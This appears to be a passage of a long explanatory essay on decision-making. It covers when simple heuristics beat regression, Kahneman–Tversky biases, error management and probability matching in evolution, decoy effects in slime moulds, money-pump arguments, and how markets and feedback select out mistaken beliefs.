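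The number of examples matters too. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training cases but lost to it after 100. Şimşek and Buckmann found that tallying was the most accurate with very few examples. Tallying needs to learn only which way each cue points, and much of that can be learned from one example. If a cue is right 70% of the time, a person who learns its direction from one example decides correctly 58% of the time, the same figure as for an agent that acts on one mental sample. That is 83% of the accuracy the cue could provide, and the share is no lower for any other cue.

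Take-the-best predicts better than more flexible rules mainly because it has lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that calculates each cue's validity only on the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. This conditional version allows for overlap between cues and fits known data better, but it predicted the populations of new cities worse. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues and sharply falling weights, however, the conditional version predicted better. A rule whose bias suits the environment perfectly can therefore still predict worse than one that learns the order of the cues more reliably.

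People seem to adjust to some of these conditions. In a 2002 experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. The answer that the experimenters marked as correct matched take-the-best about 90% of the time for one group, and matched a weighted sum of all the cues about as often for another. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second.

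These rules are not always easy to use, though. A person must already know the validities of the cues and have ranked the cues by them, and the count of 2.4 cues per decision leaves out that work. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017) found that people were slower with take-the-best than with tallying and did worse with it under time pressure, even though take-the-best uses less information. These results reversed when a different display made the relevant cue easier to find.

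### Heuristics as extreme priors

In the bus example, going halfway between the fixed guess and the observed average beats both. A Bayesian commuter would arrive at a similar compromise. Suppose the averages of different routes of this length follow a bell curve around 30 minutes with variance η², and single trips follow a bell curve around their route's average. After n trips, the best prediction gives the observed average a weight of

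η² / (η² + 100/n)

and gives 30 minutes the rest. With η² = 16 and four trips, the observed average gets 39% of the weight. As η² approaches zero, the commuter's prior belief becomes infinitely strong and the trips count for nothing. As η² grows, the commuter relies on the trips alone.

Parpart and colleagues proved that tallying has the same relation to regression. In their first model, the agent knows which way each cue points and starts with a prior belief that the weights are close to zero. A stronger prior pulls all the weights towards zero, but also pulls their ratios towards one. Only the relative weights matter when comparing two cities, so in the limit the agent makes exactly the same decisions as tallying. With a very weak prior, its decisions match those of a regression in which each weight must keep its known sign.

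Take-the-best requires another model, whose prior suppresses the correlations between cues without affecting the information from each individual cue. When the prior is infinitely strong, only the cue validities remain. An agent that then follows the single strongest cue is using take-the-best, while one that counts the cues favoring each option is tallying. The prior therefore explains why take-the-best ignores correlations, but not why it relies on one cue, which is a separate assumption.

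Priors of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 of the earlier data sets, in both models. In the first model, even regression beat tallying, because the agent already knew each cue's direction, so regression could not get it wrong. These results contradict Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that a mind may gain nothing from more complex strategies even if thinking takes no time or effort. Ignoring information can work better than a method that relies too heavily on a small sample, but giving the information less weight works better than ignoring it.

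The simulations don't show that a real agent could easily do this. Parpart and colleagues varied the strength of the prior and compared the results, but an agent in an unfamiliar setting would have to choose the strength before seeing how well it worked. The simulations also leave open whether the brain could compute the intermediate models. If it can't, simple rules may be an approximation that takes less computation, as resource-rational analysis would suggest. If it can, people may only appear to use take-the-best because their real method usually gives the same answers. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter could keep the most valid cue fixed and change the others. Someone who uses take-the-best would never change their answer, while someone with an intermediate prior sometimes would.

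### Sound rules or errors of judgment

Kahneman and Tversky used the word "bias" differently, to mean a gap between people's judgments and a norm of logic or probability. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident, who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time, reports that the taxi was blue. Several hundred people estimated the probability that it was blue, and their most common answer was 80%. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would report 12 of the 15 blue taxis and 17 of the 85 green ones as blue. The probability is therefore 12 in 29, or about 41%.

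Kahneman and Tversky consider such answers errors because people neglect information in front of them, and do so in the same direction each time. In their view, overcoming the bias would improve people's decisions. Gigerenzer replies that this approach treats every bias as a defect, although a biased rule can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Psychologists had often called it irrational to stop at the first useful cue or ignore correlations between cues, but take-the-best does both and predicts well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute is substantive, although Kahneman and Tversky maintained in a 1996 exchange that it was merely about terms.

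Part of the disagreement is over how to judge a rule. Gigerenzer wants to judge it by how often it succeeds in its environment rather than by whether its answers are consistent. The prediction contests support him to the extent that a method can use all the data correctly by its own standards and still predict worse. *Cognitive success* adds that coherent probabilities protect a person from guaranteed loss, but that no method of learning from experience is the best everywhere. Consistency still matters, because take-the-best could not work if its ranking of cues were circular. The argument from variance also can't be used to defend people's answers to the taxi problem, which supplies every number and leaves nothing to estimate. A better defence is that 41% may not be the only reasonable answer. Michael Birnbaum objected in 1979 that the problem requires a theory of how witnesses testify.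 For example, a witness who knows that blue taxis are rare might report seeing one only when very sure.

The two sides also disagree about whether people understand a task as the experimenter does, and here experiments can help more. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems describes a woman named Linda in a way that suggests she is a feminist. Many people judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler, asking which is more frequent instead of which is more probable reduced this error from 77% to 27%. That same year, Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people no longer neglected how common each profession was when they drew the personality descriptions blindly from an urn themselves. Much of the error therefore depends on how the task is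 presented, although the 27% who still got the Linda problem wrong are too many to dismiss.

Some wrong answers are correct for a slightly different question. People tend to think that a fair coin is more likely to produce three heads and then a tail than four heads in a row. The two are equally likely in exactly four tosses, but Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out in 2009 that people see longer, finite runs of tosses. Of the 32 possible runs of five tosses, four contain three heads followed by a tail, and three contain four heads in a row.

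It is harder to establish how often people make such errors outside the laboratory. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that nearly every experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition was designed to reveal a violation of some norm, so the 77% in the Linda problem is not an error rate for ordinary judgments. The 71% that take-the-best achieved doesn't show how often people err either, because it measures a rule running on a computer. The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the 1950s that experimenters should sample situations from people's natural surroundings as carefully as they sample people. An estimate of everyday error would need such a sample.

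## What natural selection favours

A simple rule suits its environment only if some process has matched the two. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues describe six processes that can do this. Thinking, learning and development work within one individual's life, while markets, culture and genetic evolution work across a population.

| Process | How it improves behaviour | How it can fail |
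|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The agent works out what to do in a single decision | It has the wrong idea of causes, or doesn't act on what it knows |
| Learning | The agent adjusts to the results of earlier decisions | Feedback is late, incomplete or misleading |
| Development | The young grow up suited to the conditions they meet early in life | Conditions change after the most sensitive period |
| Market selection | Money moves to those who choose profitably | It pays to copy other people's mistakes |
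| Cultural evolution | People copy successful others and inherit useful practices | People ignore what they know and follow the crowd, or take a practice where it no longer works |
| Genetic evolution | Heritable traits that aid reproduction spread | Useful variants never arise, or the environment changes |

Some of these failures produce errors in a predictable direction. Someone who has one bad meal at a good restaurant may never return to correct the mistake, while someone who has one good meal at a bad restaurant will go back and learn that it is bad. Such learners end up too pessimistic more often than too optimistic, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. A failure of development can last much longer. Children from hostile homes stay unusually alert to threats long after they move to another household.

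Slower processes such as genetic evolution also shape faster ones such as learning. Infants learn from experience using expectations about objects and people that they seem to have inherited. Learning therefore depends heavily on what genetic evolution favours, and genetic evolution does not directly favour consistency or truth.

### Fitness, consistency and truth

Biologists judge behaviour by fitness, roughly an individual's success in leaving descendants. Economists judge it by whether choices are consistent, and many philosophers and psychologists judge it by the quality of the reasoning behind those choices. Bhui and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of rationality. They cite many studies in which animals chose consistently, perhaps because simple mechanisms have fewer ways to produce inconsistent choices.

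The three standards sometimes agree. Theorists have derived both the axioms of expected utility and Bayes' rule from evolutionary models, so under the right conditions selection produces the textbook agent. But a belief affects fitness only through what the animal does, and a choice only through its effect on the number of descendants. A false belief can therefore spread if it leads to actions that leave more descendants. One proposal is that people deceive themselves because this makes them better at deceiving others. Selection can also favour choices that look inconsistent because the observer's description of the options leaves out something that matters for reproduction.

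### When one error costs more than the other

Suppose an animal hears a rustle that may be a predator. It loses 1 unit of fitness if it flees from nothing and 100 if it stays when a predator is there. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected loss is 1 − p from fleeing and 100p from staying. The animal should flee whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/101.

An animal that follows this rule will usually be wrong when it flees, unless most of the signs it reacts to are clear. If two rustles in a hundred come from a predator and all hundred sound alike, it flees every time, is wrong 98 times and loses 98 units. An animal that never flees is right 98 times but loses 200 units.

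Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, call this principle error management and use it to explain a wide range of human biases. In their version, the animal sees some evidence e and should act as if the danger is real when

P(e | danger) / P(e | no danger) > [P(no danger) / P(danger)] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

In one example, there are nine sticks for every snake, and a false alarm means a loss of 1. If a miss means a loss of 50, the threshold is 9/50, or 0.18, so the animal should jump back even from a shape that is five times as likely to be seen when the object is a stick as when it is a snake. If a miss means a loss of only 1, the threshold is 9, and the animal should jump only on strong evidence.

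The bias can also run the other way. Haselton and Nettle consider a woman judging whether a man would stay and help to raise a child. They suppose that 60% of men would, and that wrongly rejecting such a man means a loss of 5, while wrongly trusting a deserter means a loss of 30. She should then trust a man only if the evidence is about four times as likely to come from a man who would stay as from one who would desert. They connect this with a 2000 study by Haselton and David Buss in which women tended to underestimate men's commitment.

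Evidence from hearing leaves less room for interpretation. Neuhoff and colleagues moved loudspeakers on cables and found that sounds growing louder seemed to move faster than matched sounds growing quieter, and seemed closer at the same distance. Growing loudness usually means that something is approaching, and preparing too early is less harmful than preparing too late. Johnson (2013) argues that the principle is robust because researchers in several disciplines arrived at it independently. Their agreement supports the logic more than any particular application of it, since anyone who works out the best response when one error does more harm than another will reach the same principle.

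### Biased action or biased belief

The fleeing animal can know that the chance of a predator is only 2% and flee anyway, without believing anything false. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) object on these grounds that the unequal harm done by the two kinds of error explains a bias in action but not in belief. Haselton and Nettle blur the difference by defining belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true." If their theory covers only action, it adds little to expected utility theory, in which agents already weigh errors by the harm each error does.

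A listener who hears an approaching object and expects it too early is better off than one who expects it too late. But a listener with an accurate estimate can also prepare early, and still has the right arrival time for other purposes. To explain why selection produced the false estimate, the theory must add that something prevented an accurate one. McKay and Efferson suggest that the nerve tissue needed for accurate inference in every domain might require too many resources. With that addition, the theory implies, as expected utility doesn't, that if beliefs must be somewhat wrong, selection will favour the less harmful errors. Nobody has yet established that such a limit exists in the cases the theory is meant to explain.

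Behaviour alone rarely reveals which kind of bias an agent has. An animal that flees too often may overestimate the chance of a predator or the harm a predator would do. It may also be too quick to assume that it is somewhere that missing a predator is especially harmful. McKay and Efferson show that infinitely many combinations of these three would produce the same rate of fleeing, but the combinations lead to different predictions once circumstances change. If fleeing needlessly becomes as harmful as missing a predator and the animal learns this, an animal with accurate beliefs will stop fleeing from faint rustles, while one that overestimates the chance of a predator will keep fleeing.

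An experiment can therefore isolate belief by giving different errors equal consequences. In a 2009 computer game by Wilke and Barrett, people searched for fruit and other resources and predicted whether each attempt would succeed. Every correct prediction earned the same amount. People expected successes and failures to come in streaks, although the sequences were as random as coin tosses, and they showed no sign of learning otherwise. This looks like a biased belief, perhaps left over from foraging for things that grow in clumps. But McKay and Efferson point out that no strategy predicts coin tosses better than any other, so someone who knew the sequence was random could have bet on streaks without losing anything. A sequence in which successes and failures alternate more often than they would by chance would avoid this problem, because betting on streaks would then lose money.

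### When a whole lineage shares the risk

In error management, what is best for the individual is also best for its lineage. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, describe a case in which the two differ. Suppose an animal nests once in its life, either in the valley or on the ridge. Seven years in ten are dry. In dry years, a valley nest produces three young and a ridge nest produces none. In wet years, the reverse is true. The animal can't tell which kind of year is coming, and its young inherit its tendency to choose the valley.

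The best choice for one animal that wants as many young as possible is the valley, which gives 2.1 on average. But a lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. Suppose instead that each member chooses the valley with probability x. If the lineage is large, a dry year multiplies it by 3x and a wet year by 3(1 − x). Growth compounds from year to year, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

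log 3 + 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x).

The first term is the same for every x. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives 0.7/x = 0.3/(1 − x), so x = 0.7. Members of the winning lineage choose the valley 70% of the time, which is how often it is the right choice. This is probability matching. The sampling account explains it by the effort thinking takes, but the animals here do no thinking.

| Share nesting in the valley | Average young per animal | Size after seven dry and three wet years |
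|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 58 times the original |
| 70% | 1.74 | 131 times |
| 90% | 1.98 | 28 times |
| 100% | 2.10 | extinct |

The result depends on every nest in the valley failing in the same year. If nests instead succeed or fail independently, for example because predators find some and miss others, a large lineage gets close to the average result every year and grows by a factor of 3 × [0.7x + 0.3(1 − x)]. This factor rises steadily with x, so the lineage that always chooses the valley grows by a factor of 2.1 a year and the matching lineage by only 1.74. After ten years the first is more than six times as large. When risks are independent, selection therefore favours the choice that is best for the individual and eliminates matching.

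Exact matching also requires that a wrong choice leave no young. If a nest in the wrong place still produced one offspring, Brennan and Lo's general formula would put the best share of nests in the valley at 90%. If it produced two, the lineage should always choose the valley. Brennan and Lo suggest this is why experimenters sometimes find matching and sometimes other mixtures.

The same compounding produces an aversion to risk. A lineage that has two young per animal in half the years and four in the rest grows eightfold over a typical pair of years, while one that always has three grows ninefold, although both average three a year. The first lineage would need 4.5 young per animal in its good years to keep up.

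Researchers have reported probability matching in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates, which Brennan and Lo take as a hint of an ancient common origin. But their model fits these experiments poorly. Animals in the model choose once in a lifetime, reproduce asexually and never learn. A laboratory pigeon pecks hundreds of times for small rewards that add up, and its lineage doesn't die out if it pecks the wrong key all afternoon. For choices like these, always picking the better option earns the most food, as it does when risks are independent. Brennan and Lo accept that selection does not act on choices that don't affect reproduction. To explain the pigeon's behaviour, they would have to show that a habit suited to rare, shared disasters has spread to everyday choices.

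### Preference cycles in a well-fed forager

The nesting animals randomize without contradicting themselves. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston argued in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that a forager that gets as much food as possible can appear to contradict itself. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* describes the cycle they found, in which the best policy chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

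A small example has the same cycle. An animal eats two meals, choosing from foods A, B and C, which are worth 4, 6 and 8 units. It can't eat the same food twice. A is never available at the second meal. B is available then only if it was on offer at the first meal and the animal left it. C is available three times in four, whether or not it was on offer at the first meal. At the second meal the animal takes the best food it finds.

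| Foods at the first meal | Expected total if it takes the first | Expected total if it takes the second |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| B or C | 6 + 6 = 12 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| A or C | 4 + 6 = 10 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The animal takes A over C because A is about to vanish and C will probably still be there. It takes B over A because a good second meal is likely either way, so it does better to start with the larger of the two foods. It also violates what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the preference between two others. The animal chooses A when the options are A and C, but switches to C when B is added, because eating C first and B second then gives the best total, 14.

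An observer who records only the first meal will see the animal's choices form a cycle, but recording both meals shows that it always picks the larger total and never violates an axiom. The choices seem to conflict because "A" means "A and then probably C" in one pair and something else in another. The model shows that an apparent contradiction can be the best policy. Showing that a particular animal's contradictions arise this way would require knowing how its foods come and go.

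An animal's condition can similarly make its choices look irrational, as Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik explain in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*. If one set of options leaves an animal hungrier than another, the animal may choose differently in the two settings while following a single rule about what to eat at each level of hunger. Experimenters testing for consistency therefore have to keep hunger the same.

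### Choosing without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a useful test case because it has no nerve cells. It spends most of its life as a single cell with many nuclei, forming a mat that spreads towards food. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) asked whether it values each food separately or only in comparison with the others on offer.

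Latty and Beekman offered slime moulds food with three different concentrations of oatmeal, placed either in the dark or in light, which harms the moulds. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes the main comparison, between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in the light. Each option was better in one respect, and the moulds split about evenly between them. Latty and Beekman then added a third option, 1% oatmeal in the dark. Few moulds should choose it, since the 3% option was just as dark and had more food. But according to the magazine Discover, the split between the original two changed to about 80% for the dark one and 20% for the lit one.

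Shoppers choosing between two products can change their preference when the shop adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them. Psychologists call the third product a decoy. Slime moulds show the same pattern, and because they have no brains, the effect in them can't come from anything peculiar to brains. It also seems to require a trade-off between two qualities, because the review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that the moulds consistently choose the better option when the options differ in only one quality.

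The shift may do the mould very little harm. Its choices were evenly split between the two foods at first, and if that means the foods were equally good for it, moving to 80% loses nothing. A decoy that led it to a clearly worse food would be much stronger evidence of an error. The poor third food might also be informative, as in the foraging model, if weak food in the dark usually means that other dark places hold food too. Latty and Beekman's design does not rule this out.

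Other species give mixed results. Hemingway (2021) lists decoy effects in frogs, fish and slime moulds, but adds that the conditions that produce them are poorly understood. Bateson (2002) gave starlings three feeding options that differed in how much the number of pellets varied. The birds' choices contained no cycles, and adding the third option did not make them choose either of the others more often, but it did increase their preference for the best option relative to the second best. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nest sites as a colony, are immune to decoys in some situations. Predicting a decoy effect therefore requires knowledge of the species and the task, not just a general law that all organisms compare options.

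### Rules that outlive their environment

Selection works on past generations, so it can leave an animal with a rule that suited its ancestors better than it suits the animal, which biologists call mismatch. Suppose the animal that flees from every rustle reaches an island where the worst thing that causes a rustle is a thief that takes food worth 4 units. If thieves cause two rustles in a hundred, an animal that stays put now loses 8 units per hundred rustles, while one that follows the inherited rule still loses 98. The same behaviour that used to reduce the animal's losses is now a large and very regular error.

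Mismatch makes errors easier to predict only when researchers know the old environment rather than inventing one to fit the errors. In a 1979 paper, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised many evolutionary biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits, inventing a use for each, and replacing any story that failed with another of the same kind. They famously compared some traits to spandrels, the tapering spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. Artists decorate these spaces, but architects do not put them there to hold the decoration.

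A trait can be a by-product in the same sense. Bhui and colleagues mention that one gene often affects several traits, so a harmful or useless trait can spread along with a useful one. Chance can also spread a trait, especially in a small population. Probability matching might be a by-product of a way of learning that takes little effort, and the decoy effect a by-product of judging things by comparison.

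Error management theory is open to the charge of explaining biases only after the fact, because it can account for both caution and boldness. "The Paranoid Optimist" (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) takes its title from this pairing and opens with two proverbs that give opposite advice. If a theorist can decide how harmful each error is after seeing the bias, the theory will fit any bias. Researchers had also known for years that people hear approaching sounds as closer than they are and too readily link pictures of snakes with electric shocks, so explaining these findings in 2006 was not a prediction. The usual reply is that a hypothesis about adaptation is no worse than any other if it leads to new predictions that could fail. McKay and Efferson make the narrower claim that such thinking is better for predicting what an organism does than how its mind does it.

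That reply is fair where theorists specify in advance how harmful each error is. A researcher studying sounds could measure how much listeners lose by preparing too early or too late, then look for situations in which preparing too early is worse. Someone about to catch a ball or step onto a moving walkway, for example, gains nothing from an early start. If the bias reflects selection for the less harmful error in each kind of situation, it should shrink or reverse there, but if it is a by-product of how the ear responds to growing loudness, it should stay the same. An unchanged bias could also come from an adaptation too coarse to distinguish these situations, so it would be weaker evidence than a bias that shrank or reversed.

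The nesting model allows a cleaner comparison because it implies that matching should not evolve when each individual's luck is independent. Biologists could compare species whose young die mainly in bad years with related species whose young die one nest at a time. They could also keep a fast-breeding organism for many generations in two settings, one where all individuals share the same luck and one where each has its own. Brennan and Lo's account predicts that mixed choices will spread only when luck is shared. If matching comes from deciding on a single mental sample, it should be equally common in both settings.

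## When competition and learning remove errors

Competition and experience can sometimes remove an error within days, while natural selection takes generations. The usual argument is that an inconsistent agent keeps losing money to others until it changes or has no money left. Whether this happens depends on the size of the loss, who gains from it, and whether the agent can see that it is losing.

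### The money pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank means only slightly less pay, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The professor holds A, and the dean charges $20 for each change of contract. The professor pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, at which point the dean can start again.

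For this to work, the dean has to know about the cycle, control the contracts, and make several offers, since a single swap only gives the professor a contract worth the $20. The professor also has to treat each offer as if it were the last. A professor who knows that exactly three offers are coming will foresee paying to swap B for A at the end. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with A and $60 less, while refusing it means keeping C and having paid $20. The professor prefers C, so refuses the second offer and has lost nothing by their own standards.

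A cleverer dean can still profit from a professor who looks ahead, by announcing these offers in advance:

1. Pay $20 and keep A for good.
2. If you refuse, you may swap A for B free of charge.
3. If you refuse again, you may swap A for C free of charge.

The professor would take C at the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A with $20 less and B, so the professor pays. Refusing all three offers would have kept A without paying anything. Losing money to someone who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson prefers this version, in which the dean knows nothing that the professor doesn't.

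Few people ever meet such a dean. The online essay *Agency and Coherence* argues that a lifeless environment contains traps for inconsistent agents only by chance, whereas consistent agents will look for inconsistent ones and exploit them. The pressure to be consistent therefore depends on which other agents an agent deals with. A victim can also escape without becoming consistent. If the professor stops paying for swaps after losing the first $60, the cyclic preferences remain but do no further harm.

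### Preferences with gaps

An agent may also have no preference between two options, which is different from being indifferent. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who is indifferent would choose the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who cannot compare the two might still have no preference. No utility function can represent the second person's preferences, because if the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would settle the choice.

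Such a person could be exploited without ever acting against a preference. They might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. They can prevent this by remembering which options they have turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would then refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it looks ahead.

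The rule can make behaviour look erratic. Someone who started with the album might trade it for the egg, while someone who had earlier given up the egg and a dollar would refuse the same trade. To predict both choices, an observer needs to know the history of trades as well as the current offer.

John Wentworth, a researcher on AI alignment, argued that markets and committees also have gaps of this kind. A committee in which every member has a veto often keeps what it has, so nobody can lead it through a series of changes back to where it started. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws part of that argument. It describes two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if neither objects. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows.

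| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Suppose in a year they get 40 chances to change mushroom to anchovy and 80 chances to change anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree that John will accept all 40 and David will toss a coin to decide each of the 80. On average, the number of anchovy pizzas stays the same and 40 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, so John and David each gain 40 units of utility. Such a contract can lead the pair to behave like a single agent with a utility function.

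This contract requires John and David to agree on how often each offer will come, and to keep their promises when a particular pizza disappoints them. Without it, they miss a gain but lose nothing they already have. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* argues that many real systems avoid money pumps but far fewer take every certain gain. This seems plausible, because anyone who spots a cycle can profit from it at once, while profiting from a missed gain requires designing a contract and persuading all parties to sign it. Cycles in preferences should therefore disappear sooner than gaps.

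### How a market selects beliefs

The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) argued that competition would drive out people who behave irrationally and leave those who act as if they were maximizing. In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the idea to financial markets, expecting investors with wrong beliefs to lose their money to better-informed ones. Blume and Easley write in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2002) that economists accepted this argument for decades before anyone analysed it carefully.

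Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, use a simple market to show how the selection happens. Each round has two possible outcomes, such as heads and tails, and traders buy securities that pay €1 if a particular outcome occurs. Every trader saves the same fraction of their wealth and divides it between the securities in proportion to the probabilities they assign to the outcomes. This is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of what they consume.

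Suppose the coin is fair. Ann believes the probability of heads is 0.5, Bob believes it is 0.6, and each invests €100. Together they put €110 on heads and €90 on tails, so the heads security costs €0.55 and the tails security €0.45.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in heads | €50 | €60 |
| Invests in tails | €50 | €40 |
| Receives after heads | €90.91 | €109.09 |
| Receives after tails | €111.11 | €88.89 |

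Each head multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.8. One of each multiplies it by 0.96, so Bob typically falls behind by about 2% a round. If p is the true probability of heads and q is what a trader believes, the trader's average rate of loss relative to someone with correct beliefs is

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For Bob, I = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. His relative wealth therefore halves in about ln 2/0.0204 = 34 rounds. The price of the heads security is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs, so it moves from 0.55 towards the true value of 0.5 as Bob's share of the wealth shrinks.

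Luck can hide this process for a long time. After 34 rounds, Bob is still richer than Ann about 30% of the time, and after 340 rounds about 3% of the time. An error one-tenth as large takes about a hundred times longer to disappear. If Bob put the probability at 0.51 instead of 0.6, his relative wealth would take about 3,500 rounds to halve.

The same arithmetic applies to learning. Suppose an observer begins by thinking that 0.5 and 0.6 are equally likely to be the true probability of heads. By Bayes' rule, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.8, just as in the ratio of Bob's wealth to Ann's. After 34 typical tosses, the odds in favour of the right answer are only two to one, and reaching 20 to one takes about 150 tosses. That is about seven months for someone who trades every day, and more than a lifetime for someone who makes one such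 decision a year.

### When wrong beliefs survive

A market can only select from the beliefs its traders hold. Suppose two traders with equal wealth bet on a fair coin, and one believes the probability of heads is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.58. The opening price of 0.49 is almost exactly right because their errors nearly cancel. But 0.58 is closer to the truth than 0.4, so the second trader gradually accumulates the wealth and the price moves to 0.58, making it less accurate than it was at the start. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when a market selects its single most accurate trader, it loses whatever accuracy came from averaging opposite biases.

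Patience can also make up for a wrong belief. In Blume and Easley's model, the long-run winner is the trader with the highest value of ln β − I, where β is the fraction of wealth the trader saves each round and I measures the error in the trader's belief. If Ann saves 95% and Bob 97%, she scores −0.0513 and he scores −0.0509. Bob ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles at his mistaken estimate of 0.6.

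These results require complete markets, in which people can trade on every event that might affect them. Under that condition, attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. Blume and Easley show that the results can fail when markets are incomplete, even if all traders are equally patient. A wrong belief can then lead a trader to save more, and the extra saving can more than offset the losses from bad investments. An optimist might save more because saving looks profitable, while a pessimist might do so to make up for low expected returns. Which of them saves more depends on their utility function, so there is no general rule about which one survives.

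In two papers from 1990 and 1991, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued, contrary to Friedman, that noise traders, who trade on mistaken beliefs, can come to dominate a market if they are overconfident. In a simple example, an investment doubles or halves the stake with equal probability, and trading doesn't affect its price. One trader knows the odds and stakes 20% of her wealth each time, the best choice given how much she dislikes risk. Another dislikes risk just as much but thinks the chance of doubling is about 66%, so he stakes 40%. Over one good and one bad round, her wealth grows by 8% and his by 12%.

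His mistake offsets his caution, and even reasonable caution slows the growth of wealth. Greater overconfidence would eventually hurt him, since the wealth of someone who stakes more than 80% grows more slowly than the cautious trader's. Blume and Easley point out that De Long and colleagues did not analyse a full equilibrium, because their traders cannot affect the prices they pay. The 1990s papers therefore do not refute the result for complete markets, but they do show that the richest trader need not be the one who makes the best choices.

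Errors also last when other people gain by going along with them. Bhui and colleagues contrast two games. In one, each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly, and expects others to do so, all guess zero. Suppose instead that one player in ten always guesses 50 and the others know this. The others' best guess is then 8.3, which amplifies the error by raising the average to 12.5, compared with 5 if they had guessed zero. In the other game, firms decide whether to enter a market with limited room. If ten firms can make a profit and three enter without thinking, fewer of the other firms can choose to enter, keeping the total at about ten. In experiments, guesses in the first game end up far above zero, while the number of entrants in the second comes close to what theory predicts.

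A financial market can resemble either game. Traders who sell an overpriced share push its price back down. But this takes time and money, and if the price rises further first, they may run out of money before it falls. In that case, traders may earn more by buying the share and reselling it before the fall. So even when a price is wrong, skilled traders may not correct it.

### Kind and wicked feedback

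People can learn to avoid an error only if they see its results. Psychologists call a learning environment kind when feedback is prompt, complete, unbiased and clear. They call it wicked when feedback comes late, leaves out some outcomes, mixes several causes together or has little to do with the decisions the learner will face later. The professor who pays $60 in an afternoon and still has the same contract is in a very kind environment. Bob's feedback is prompt but depends heavily on chance, so even an attentive learner would need many rounds to benefit from it.

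According to Bhui and colleagues, people make larger errors when they answer a problem once from a written description than when they can practise and see results. This difference may explain part of the dispute between researchers who emphasize good reasoning and those who emphasize bias. It also means that an error in a single laboratory problem is weak evidence about someone who solves similar problems every day with good feedback, but stronger evidence about someone who rarely finds out how their decisions turned out.

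The same person may get both kinds of feedback in one job. An investor who buys a share sees its price every day. Once the investor sells it, the share disappears from the account, and a sale at a profit looks like a success even if the price then doubles. Experience should therefore improve buying decisions more than selling decisions, unless the investor tracks shares already sold. A firm could test this explanation by showing its investors how the shares they sold have performed since. If missing feedback causes the error, their selling should improve.

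Missing outcomes can also bias errors in one direction. Suppose 100 firms take a bold risk, and ten become famous while 90 fail. Another 100 firms are cautious, and two become famous while the rest do moderately well. A manager who studies only the famous firms will find that ten of the 12 were bold and conclude that boldness leads to success. More case studies chosen in the same way would strengthen this belief. Under a noise model, the manager's mistakes would shrink as the sample grew, but here they don't, because the sample excludes the firms that failed.

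### Selection theorems

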